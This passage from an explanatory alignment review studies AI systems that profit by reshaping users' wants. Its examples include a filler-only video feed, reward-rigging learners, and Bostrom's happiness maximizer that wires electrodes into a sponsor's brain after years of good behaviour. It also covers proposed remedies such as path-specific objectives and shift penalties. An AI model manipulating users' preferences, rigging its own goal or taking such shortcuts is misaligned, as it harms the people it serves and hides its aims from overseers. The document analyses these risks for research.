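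One objection is that no new kind of model is needed, because an ordinary MDP could include the person's tastes in its state. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any of the objectives, though the state may have to include the whole history. But the designer must first decide whose scores to use, and scoring each step by the tastes of the moment, the obvious default, amounts to choosing real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change. Real systems would have to estimate these, but the assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the conflict remains even without that uncertainty.

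The researchers don't treat this as a reason to give up. People manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of whose scores count, so the researchers think AI systems might also make acceptable compromises, even if nobody can define the best one.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In the DR-MDP, people can score what a system does but not how their own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting them score these changes directly would help express meta-preferences. *Constructive Alignment* builds on the model in this direction. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. It also argues that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it.

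The proposed system improves its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It must not set someone's momentary wants against their deeper values, leave them regretting the outcome, shift their wants too far, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The model also separates beliefs from preferences, while the DR-MDP combines them.

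The limit on influence is based on Δ(t), the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have at step t with the system and those they would have under a chosen baseline policy. The system must keep every Δ(t) below a maximum and their sum within a budget. If we measure the feed user's tastes by the two scores, the filler feed moves them from (10, 4) to (3, 9), a distance of 7 + 5 = 12. A maximum of 11 would forbid the filler feed, and a maximum of 13 would allow it if it also stayed within the budget. The paper leaves the numbers, the baseline and the measure of distance to later work.

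It presents the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but as written the rule limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any moment. The rule would allow a sudden jump of 10 but forbid a drift to 12 over ten years.

The regret constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because both rely on the person's judgement at the end. On day 100, the feed's user would choose 100 days of filler over the mixed feed and has no false beliefs, so the filler feed passes. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the limit on influence, but *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. The framework is an improvement because it makes designers state their value judgements openly, but they still have to make those judgements.

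Lock-in can also happen across a whole population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal assistant. Their concern is similar, though they don't use DR-MDPs. At every step, each assistant moves its estimate of its user's values a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards that estimate and a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit current circumstances. Chance and the people around the user also affect the user's values.

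Leaving out chance and other people, suppose that circumstances change so that the most suitable values move by v at every step. The rules then imply that the user settles at a distance behind them of

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With invented values of v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant stays 0.1 behind. With an assistant that has α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the person stays 0.4 behind. The assistant in this model acts on what it learned about its user some time ago, without any plan to change them. People also use the assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, so a user and an assistant can fall behind together without the user relying on it any less.

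Tomašev and colleagues conclude that fixed-strength alignment risks lock-in and that a more adaptive kind may be preferable. Their model can't show how large the effect would be, because its strength is an assumption. The model also measures a person's loss by how far their values are from those that suit their circumstances, though they grant that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. In a country where obedience is rewarded, an assistant that reminded its user of older values would slow the kind of adaptation that worried Elster and Sen.

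## Can systems be built that do not gain by changing their users?

The eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared differ mainly in whose scores count. Some researchers try to make that question matter less by training a system so that it gains nothing extra when its users' wants change. Others would put the question to the users, or stop using preferences as the target. Any method has to stop the filler feed, but it should also leave room for a good tutor, who can't do the job without changing what a pupil wants.

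### Ignoring the route through people's wants

A feed can earn high ratings by showing users what they already like, such as a documentary on day 1 for someone who likes documentaries. It can also earn them by changing what users like, as when weeks of filler lead the same person to rate filler highly on day 60. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system only on effects that don't come from changing what people want.

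"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and a user's tastes would qualify too. The system gets no credit for gains that come from changing a delicate part, but it may still use everything else to raise its score.

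When the training procedure evaluates an action, it first predicts how the user's tastes would develop if the system took some default action instead. It then works out what the action would earn if the tastes developed in that way, and trains the system on that figure. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the user's tastes, the system maximizes

U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a),

where Z_ā stands for the tastes that would follow the default and Z_a for those that would follow the action itself.

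Designers can predict Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how tastes usually drift, or by assuming that tastes stay as they are now. Carey and colleagues took the last approach when they suggested scoring a feed with a model of its users' original opinions. If the invented feed's team does the same, filler earns 4 points a day and the mixed feed earns 5.8, so showing only filler scores lower over any horizon.

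Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can push the person into a river. A robot with ordinary training pushes the person in. A robot that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the short path stayed blocked. When the researchers made this second robot act at random a tenth of the time, it took the short path if it had accidentally knocked the person into the river.

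They think this is often what we want, since the robot adapts to the world as it finds it. A feed trained this way would also gain nothing by changing its user, but if the user's tastes changed anyway, it would start supplying filler. This avoids lock-in, but it also lets a platform keep profiting from changes it caused by mistake.

In a second test, Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated news feed from Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a feed may fairly win people back by serving them well. All three ways of predicting users' interests slowed the drift in those interests. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15 percent to training time.

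But users' interests still drifted. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even a feed that picked articles at random changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate feed changed them faster. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if their wants are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage them. They compare stable wants to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live with influences from many directions. But if the posts that interest someone most today would also radicalize them, a system with no incentive to radicalize anyone will still show those posts.

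*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same limit through its definition of intention. Under that definition, a system that gains nothing by changing its users does not intend to change them, but it may still do so.

The method is also hard to apply to real people. Designers need a correct causal diagram and a way to observe what users want. To score day 60 properly, they would have to know how a user who had watched 59 days of filler, but still had the tastes of day 1, would rate the next video. No such person exists. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on simulations and extra assumptions. Designers must also make an ethical decision about which parts of a person's mind are delicate.

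### Learning a goal without rigging it

A system that works out what people want while already acting on it can gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so adopting it earns the child 10 points, compared with 1 for medicine.

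Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child asks her anyway and ends up with 9 points, instead of the 1 point from asking the father. But giving up that point is a loss by the standards of both careers.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the goal that a system can expect to end up with depends on how it behaves. It is unriggable if

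E[R | h, π] is the same for every policy π,

where R is the reward function that the system has learned by the end and h is everything that has happened so far. A feed that takes its goal from the user's latest ratings fails this test. If it shows only filler, it ends up with a goal that values filler at 9, and if it shows the mixed feed, it ends up with one that values documentaries at 10.

A process can pass the test and still let a system gain by changing its goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it aims for the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier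 than winning.

They therefore describe a stronger condition, in which the goal depends only on facts that the system discovers but can't change. They call such a process uninfluenceable. If the child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that already exists.

Designers can make any learning process meet this condition by tying its goal to what would have happened without the system. Suppose they tell a system to maximize whatever reward is written on a note an hour from now. The system can gain by writing the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written had the system never been switched on, writing the note gains it nothing.

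Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a small grid where a program could collect money or a stethoscope, or first visit either parent for instructions. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided them and took the money, because its goal gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. It valued this plan at 4.9 points but earned −0.1 by the correct goal. The learner whose goal was whatever the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

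Armstrong and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. If people can modify a learning process while the system is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle the details rigorously in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious drawback when the goal is to serve somebody's wants. A user who says on day 50 that they are tired of documentaries is modifying the goal while the system runs, and a good feed should respond. A feed designed around what the user would have wanted without it couldn't take that change into account if it had anything to do with causing it.

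### Charging for the shift

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed leaving systems able to change what people want but penalizing them for doing so. Before releasing a new recommender, a platform would forecast how it would change people, compare that forecast with the changes the platform considers safe, and penalize the recommender for the difference.

The forecast comes from a model trained on the platform's records of which lists people saw and what they picked. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and a fixed rule, the choice model, uses that estimate to predict what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the records. The network thus learns how preferences change, although nobody observes preferences directly. To test a new recommender, the platform has it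 show lists to the model, adds the model's picks to the history, and repeats this many times.

The designers have to supply the choice model, because records of picks alone can't show whether someone who picks filler likes it or just dislikes everything else on the list. When Carroll and colleagues gave their network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger errors in the model made the estimates worse.

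The proposal treats two kinds of change as safe. One is no change at all, so that people keep their initial preferences. The other is natural drift, meaning the way preferences would develop if the recommender picked at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)],

where u_t is the preferences that the user has at step t with the recommender, u_t^safe is those they would have under the safe shift, and r_t gives the value, by either set of preferences, of the item that the user picked at that step. The platform multiplies D by a weight and subtracts the result from the score.

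In the invented feed, the user rates 100 days of filler at 800, and the same days are worth 400 by the original tastes, so the distance is 800 − 400 = 400. The mixed feed doesn't change the user and has a distance of 0. With a weight w, filler stays ahead only if

800 − 400w > 580, that is, if w < 0.55.

Over 100 days, the feed does not gain by reshaping the user if the weight is above 0.55. Over longer periods the weight has to be higher, because the feed has more time to benefit from the new tastes. With a weight of 0.6, filler would score 2,150 over a year after the penalty, and the mixed feed 2,117. The weight must be at least 0.64 to remove the gain over every period.

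The penalized score equals (1 − w) × 800 + w × 400, a weighted average of the user's ratings at the time and the value judged by their original tastes. So the penalty is a compromise between two of the eight objectives, real-time reward and initial reward. A high weight protects the user from the feed's influence but moves the system closer to lock-in.

Using natural drift as the safe shift can remove the protection. Suppose the platform's catalogue is mostly filler, so that a user who saw random picks would also come to prefer filler from day 21. The filler feed then has a distance of 0. The mixed feed is worth 580 by its own user's tastes and 692 by the drifting user's tastes, so its distance is −112 (the formula isn't a true distance, since it can be negative). Subtracting this negative distance gives the mixed feed a small bonus, but the filler feed still scores higher unless the weight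 is nearly 2.

Carroll and colleagues tested the proposal on simulated users whose preferences change according to a model adapted from Bernheim and colleagues. They designed the simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable, which gave a system with a long horizon an incentive to push users towards them. The table shows how each recommender scored under three sets of preferences.

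| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the sum, the long-horizon recommender did 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 percent worse than the penalized one. The penalized recommender's lead is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximize that same sum. But the penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's score for what users liked at the time by 30 percent, leaving it below the myopic one. That score is the closest to what a platform earns from, so few companies would accept the drop voluntarily.

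A real platform would have to train and judge its recommender on the learned model of users, since nobody can read users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still helped greatly, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized one at 7.17, more than twice its true value. An auditor who relied on the model would have seen that the recommender was changing people but would have underestimated the harm. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that these results would carry over to real users, whose preferences also change along with their beliefs about the world.

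### Asking people how they want to change

A platform could ask its users which changes to their preferences they would accept, instead of choosing a safe shift for them. Franklin and colleagues call people's wishes about how their preferences change "preference-change preferences". They think people have strong reason to favour methods that serve their interests, help them towards their own goals and don't manipulate them.

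One proposal is to borrow the sludge audit from behavioural science. Sludge is design that works against the person using it, such as a needlessly long cancellation form. The audit identifies the mechanisms that change people and removes those that conflict with how people want to change. An audit of the filler feed would show that it holds back documentaries, which is easier to establish than what its user now wants.

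Franklin and colleagues argue that trusting what a user would want after calm reflection with all the facts is itself a meta-preference, since some people feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of their lives. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes to like jazz more may not want a music service to act on that wish every day.

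*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, turns some of these wishes into limits on a system, including the caps on its influence at each step and in total. The filler feed keeps its user 12 points from the original tastes for 80 days, which adds up to 960, so a total cap of 500 would forbid it. But a team could stay under that cap and change the user just as completely by starting on day 60, because 41 days at 12 points add up to 492. The cap on each step has to prevent this late change.

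Kanwal and Tran point out that designers who can't observe preferences could compare what people choose in a fixed situation. A team could, for example, offer a documentary and a piece of filler on the same evening. Their model also separates what a system does from how its designers present it. If videos play automatically, the influence of autoplay comes from the designers, and retraining the system won't remove it.

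They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to broad values. Their limit on conflict between the layers would protect a viewer who watches filler every evening but still thinks of herself as someone who follows world affairs. Once she stops thinking of herself that way, the conflict disappears and the limit no longer protects her.

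Asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's preferences varied with whether they chose, rated or priced the options, and in which people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described it by its survival rate than by its mortality rate. A platform that asks "Shall we help you discover new favourites?" will probably get more consent than one that asks "May we change your taste?", even if both questions describe the same feed.

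The papers by Farquhar, Armstrong, Carroll and their colleagues report tests only in simulations, and *Constructive Alignment* reports no experiment. In a screen-time experiment with real people by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most participants chose to limit their own future use, which suggests that many people would set limits in advance if a platform let them. But it is easier to decide how many minutes to spend on an app than how much to let one's tastes change, and the experiment didn't test whether limits protect what people want.

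### Standards for the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. When a person's preferences change over time or differ between contexts, it is unclear what it means for a system to be aligned with them. The paper proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A narrow tool would have to meet criteria for its task, and a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

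People already judge work in many jobs this way. A librarian who hid the good novels because thrillers were cheaper to replace would be a bad librarian, even if every borrower came to love thrillers. A similar standard for video feeds could forbid withholding programmes in order to shape viewers' tastes. By that standard, we could say the filler feed is wrong without deciding whether viewers' original tastes or their later ones count.

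Standards for roles also provide information missing from the scores for Bob and Diana. A trainer's job includes getting tired people to exercise, but a feed's job doesn't include making people believe in conspiracies.

According to *Constructive Alignment*, the 2025 paper *Full-Stack Alignment* extends the idea from AI systems to the organizations and institutions around them. A company's sales targets, for example, would have to fit the same norms as its software. Kanwal and Tran object that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes this consistency but offers no mechanism for training or controlling a system to produce it.

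Standards for a single system have a similar gap, because somebody has to turn "a good assistant" into something that training can score. If the score comes from users' ratings of their assistant, the system can gain by changing what they expect of it. Negotiating the standard doesn't remove the problem, because people who have lived with filler for years may agree to a low one. Standards resist this better when they come partly from outside, as medical ethics does for doctors, and when someone other than the users checks them.

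Law is one way to impose such a standard. Article 5 of the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, as Franklin and colleagues quote it, would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That wording covers hidden messages that lead a person to hurt themselves, but not most of what the filler feed does. The user sees every video, so nothing is subliminal, and the team kept the best-scoring version without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. Nobody can point to physical or psychological harm. The draft also concerns how people behave, so it would cover a system that changed what they want only if that affected their behaviour. The EU has since adopted the Act, and the final text determines what is illegal now.

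### What happens to a good tutor

Suppose a pupil values easy stories at 5 and difficult novels at 2. A tutor can give her either kind of book every day for 100 days. If she reads novels, her tastes change after 20 days, and she then values novels at 9 and easy stories still at 5. Nearly everyone would say the tutor who gave her novels did well. The penalty in the table has a weight of 0.6, which is enough to stop the filler feed over 100 days.

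| What the pupil reads | By her tastes on each day | By her original tastes | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy stories | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Difficult novels | 760 | 200 | 424 |

The penalty also stops the tutor. It is larger for the pupil than for the viewer because the pupil's enjoyment has grown more, giving a distance of 560 for the novels and 400 for the filler feed. The tutor gains by assigning novels only if the weight is below 0.46, and the filler feed loses only if the weight is above 0.55, so no weight stops the feed and still lets the tutor gain.

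A path-specific objective that holds her tastes fixed also favours easy stories, by 500 to 200. The designers could reward the tutor for her reading skill instead of her enjoyment, while still treating her tastes as delicate. The tutor could then assign novels, and she could come to love them as a side effect. But pupils who enjoy a subject practise more, and the objective ignores any gain in skill that comes through her interest. Making her curious is a large part of good teaching, and the tutor would have no reason to do it.

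A goal based on what she would have wanted without the tutor fails in the same way, because she would still have preferred easy stories.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human teacher instead of no intervention. If a good human teacher would also have brought the pupil to love novels, the system is not penalised for doing the same. A school could measure this baseline by assigning some pupils to human teachers at random. This would also help the other remedies that depend on a baseline. But the judgement that novels are worth learning to love then comes from whoever chose the teacher, and the filler feed's team could just as easily choose a rival filler feed as its baseline. The limits would also hold back a system that taught much better than the human teacher.

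Asking the pupil works if she is an adult who signed up for the course because she wanted to enjoy serious books. A nine-year-old can't give that kind of instruction, so her parents and teachers have to decide for her, based on their idea of good teaching. That is why standards for the role fit the tutor best. Under those standards, a tutor may win a child over with a well-chosen book but not by mocking her old favourites, even though both methods might produce the same scores.

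The remedies could also work together. People could use standards to decide which changes a system may aim for, so that a reading tutor may try to make children like reading but a shopping assistant may not try to make them like shopping. For other changes, designers could remove the system's incentive to change people, or penalize it for doing so. Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects, so the system would still influence people in ways nobody had approved, and someone would have to keep measuring what users want.

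## Would a far more capable happiness-maximizing system take this route?

The invented feed can influence its user only by choosing videos, and it needs 20 days of filler to change one taste. A far more capable system might be able to out-argue people, design drugs for them or alter their brains. If its goal were to make people happy, it would have to compare these methods with the ordinary method, giving people what they want.

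Nobody has built such a system, so most of the discussion relies on thought experiments. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to give it a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and this rule may leave out things the programmer takes for granted. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system reaches its goal in a way that fits the wording but horrifies the people who wrote it. In his example, retold on the website of the technology ethics think tank IEET, a system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a grin because this is more efficient than telling jokes. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

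The system may not take this shortcut until it is capable enough to find it. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a system has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all three. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and its years of good behaviour would not have warned anyone of this.

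Bostrom says that a system this intelligent might know what the sponsor meant, but that knowing this wouldn't change its goal. According to IEET, critics such as Richard Loosemore object that the argument assumes a style of AI that developers don't have to build. The objection limits the argument to systems that pursue a fixed score as far as they can, which are the systems this section is about.

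### Three goals and their shortcuts

Happiness could mean pleasure, reported satisfaction or fulfilled preferences, and a system could take different shortcuts to maximize each. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider pleasure and fulfilled preferences in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A system that maximized pleasure could add as much gloss as possible to one experience it can easily supply, such as lying still on the ground. They count a preference as fulfilled only when the desire has actually been satisfied, not when the person merely believes it has.

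The table shows which changes would raise the score under each goal if nothing else in the person's life improved.

| What the system changes | Pleasure | Reported satisfaction | Fulfilled preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings, by stimulating the brain | Yes | Probably | Only if the person wants to feel that way |
| Beliefs about whether wants have been met | Only if the belief is pleasant | Yes | No |
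| The answer the person gives | No | Yes | No |
| Wants, to fit what the person already has | Only if the person feels better for it | Yes | Yes |

A system that maximizes pleasure may still change what people want, because frustration is unpleasant. But it gains only from the better feeling, which wireheading produces more directly. A system that maximizes reported satisfaction or fulfilled preferences is rewarded for the change in wants itself. To raise reported satisfaction, a system could also lie to people or tamper with their answers. Neither would fulfill people's preferences, so fulfilling preferences is the most respectful of the three goals, but it also leaves reshaping wants as the main shortcut.

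### When changing a want is cheaper than meeting it

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a powerful system told to satisfy human desires would probably do better by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying on the ground than by running a planet-wide utopia. Their reasons are that people's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them, and that one person's wants often conflict with another's. They also quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

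They don't work out the costs, but a simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a woman wants a holiday in the mountains every year, which costs £2,000. For a single payment of £9,000, a system could change her so that she wants a weekend in the local park just as much, at £200 a year. Over T years, changing her is cheaper when

9,000 + 200T < 2,000T, that is, when T > 5.

Abundance weakens the argument. If new technology makes both holidays ten times cheaper, the system saves only £180 a year and needs 50 years to recover its £9,000. But if changing people also becomes ten times cheaper, it again breaks even in five years. A richer world is therefore safer only if the cost of meeting wants falls faster than the cost of changing them, and a system clever enough to lower one may well lower the other.

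A system that could already give everybody everything they want would also have no use for the resources it saved by making their wants easier to satisfy. In practice, changing their wants might still make satisfying them more reliable, since a storm can close a mountain road but the local park is always there. It could also raise the score if stronger wants count for more. Parfit's addictive drug, which creates a strong and easily met desire for the next dose, would then raise the score however rich the world became. Designers could remove that gain by capping how much each person's wants can add to the score.

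With a limited budget, changing what people want can sound benevolent. A system with £20,000 a year could send ten people to the mountains, or it could make a hundred people want to go to the park instead and send them all there. A defender could say that refusing to change anyone would leave ninety people with nothing.

### Wants that won't move and wants that nobody can meet

Some wants barely respond to persuasion. Nobody can talk a starving man out of wanting food, and the panel studies found that years of living with unemployment or severe disability don't fully reconcile people to them. To make people content, a system limited to words and images would therefore have to feed them, which is fairly cheap, and treat their pain, which may not be. Muehlhauser and Helm assume their system could also use drugs, neurosurgery or nanotechnology. If it could switch off hunger, it could satisfy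 a starving man's wants without feeding him, even as he wasted away. Sen's objection to judging people by their contentment would then apply in its most extreme form.

Other wants can't be met for everyone, however many resources are available. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects land, energy, human attention, care and positional goods to stay scarce even if AI makes most skilled work abundant. Positional goods are things like rank, whose value depends on other people not having them. If ten people each want to be the richest of the ten, nine will be disappointed however rich they all become. The only way to satisfy all ten is to change what some of them want.

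The argument that changing wants is easier than satisfying them is strongest when people want something only one of them can have, such as first place. The moral objection is also weaker in this case. The employer who offered a mindfulness course instead of a pay rise was withholding something it could afford, whereas no system can give first place to all ten people in a contest. Epictetus would also have advised the other nine to stop wanting it. The system could still do something less intrusive than changing what they want, such as encouraging many different contests so that more people can win one.

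Human attention is a more worrying case. It is scarce but can be supplied, and in chatbot trials, personal conversations have already moved some people towards choosing an AI over a human confidant. Finding every lonely person a friend would be a huge task for a system, and teaching them to prefer its own company would be much easier.

### How good is machine persuasion?

The best evidence on how hard it is to change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026). In three of its four experiments, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers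 limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a few minutes.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group who had chatted about something neutral, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

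These experiments measured opinions and small donations, not lasting wants. Someone who gives more after learning what a pound can buy may care about children no more than before. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

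If the change faded and the woman went back to wanting mountains every year, the system would have to pay £9,000 each time to change her preference again, which would never be worth it. But a conversation in these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and an AI can hold one for very little money. Nobody yet knows whether repeating such conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, but a system that talked to people every day might not need any single change to last.

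### Keeping present wants or adding new people

Designers could try to block the shortcut of changing people's wants by using initial reward, which scores everything by the wants people start with. This would lock in everyone's wants at once, and Muehlhauser and Helm object that it would stop moral progress at whatever point humanity had reached. A system that had fixed people's wants in 1750 would still be satisfying the wants of slave owners. Initial reward also gives no guidance about children born later, whose wants somebody has to shape.

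It is also unclear what the system should record. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A record of what people say they want would permanently preserve some made-up preferences like these.

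If the score covers everyone alive, the system could leave existing people alone and create new ones who want very little, something like what the hatcheries do in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Suppose ten people each score 6 out of 10, and the system adds thirty people who each score 10 because they want only what it can easily supply. The total rises from 60 to 360 and the average from 6 to 9, though the original ten are no better off. In Muehlhauser and Helm's extreme version, a system that maximizes pleasure fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one perfect experience.

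Most of the objections to the filler feed don't apply here, because the new people never had other tastes to lose. Whether creating them does any good is disputed in population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people or different people. On the total view, every extra life worth living makes the world better, so the thirty are a gain. Parfit showed that this view implies what he called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a large one with excellent lives.

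Others hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that the thirty weren't badly off before they existed. This rules out the shortcut, but it also implies that the woman who should wait three months to conceive would do nothing wrong by not waiting, because a child she conceived now would never have existed otherwise. A third view is that a satisfied want is no better than having no want at all. On this view, creating contented people adds nothing, but creating an ordinary child makes things worse because the child will have some unmet wants.

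A designer who distrusts all three views could have the system count only the happiness of people alive when it starts. The system would then have no reason to leave clean air or water for anyone born afterwards.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tries to avoid both changing people's wants to suit the AI and locking in the wants they have now. As Muehlhauser and Helm present it, an AI would aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to want. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and an extrapolation could give priority to that wish.

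If the extrapolation of people's wishes starts from how they were before the system influenced them, rewiring them afterwards doesn't change the target, so the system gains nothing by it. Armstrong and colleagues used a similar approach when they tied a goal to what someone would have said if the system had never been switched on. The target still leaves room for moral progress, because people's improved wishes can differ from their present ones.

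But extrapolating is itself a way of changing someone's wants, in a model instead of in the person. Suppose the model gives the feed's original user 100 more days of viewing so that they will know more. The extrapolated user will prefer filler if those days contain only filler, but will keep the old taste if they contain documentaries. Both versions of the user have more experience and can honestly say what they want, but whoever chooses the viewing determines which preference they end up with.

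Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour this family of theories, list many such questions, including which method of extrapolation to use and why, whose values to include, and how far those values would converge. They consider Yudkowsky's condition that people had "grown up farther together" especially vulnerable, since people brought up together in different ways would want different things. Yudkowsky also specifies that the extrapolation should proceed as we wish it to, which again raises the question of whose meta-preferences count. The proposal describes a better target than today's wants, but without a method for settling these choices, a designer can't tell a good extrapolation from a sophisticated reshaping of people's wants.

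### When nobody is optimizing

A society's wants could also drift towards whatever is cheap to supply, even if no single system aimed for this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, spending and support. It expects the pressure to serve people to weaken as AI replaces them in these roles.

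On their account, ideas and customs compete to spread, and a custom that badly harmed its community tended to disappear along with it. AI could remove this limit by producing and spreading culture itself. It could also test new variants much faster, leaving people less time to develop resistance to harmful ones. If thousands of companies each keep the song, companion or feed that sells best, the versions that make people want what those companies supply will spread, even if nobody intends it.

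Competition might slow this down, because companies have less reason than a single optimizer to pay for changes in taste. A company that paid £9,000 to change the woman's taste in holidays might see her book the park with a cheaper rival, whereas a single system would keep all the savings. But competition doesn't discourage changes that cost nothing extra, like the filler feed's effect on its user.

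Drift also undermines Kulveit and colleagues' measure of the danger. They call a social system aligned as far as it satisfies what humans want, but concede in a footnote that culture shapes those wants. By that measure, a culture that taught people to want only what it supplied would be perfectly aligned. They reasonably reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare, but welfare then has to mean something other than getting what one wants.

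Ruan warns that a system may become very good at satisfying wants it has helped to "induce, intensify, or narrow". The paper proposes judging an economy, as Sen did, by what people are able to do and be, including whether they can refuse, leave and revise their goals. That standard would count against a society of contented people who could no longer imagine wanting anything else. The framework is conceptual and has no data behind it yet. It also leaves the public to decide how to weigh these abilities, when people's wants may already have drifted.

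*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A drift in wants may require less progress, since feeds and chatbots are already widely used, although the shifts measured so far are mostly small. This drift would also be harder to detect than a single platform's influence, because a platform can keep some users on a different feed for comparison, while no part of a society can be kept outside its culture. The nearest substitute would be to compare countries or age groups that adopt AI at different speeds, but they differ in many other ways.
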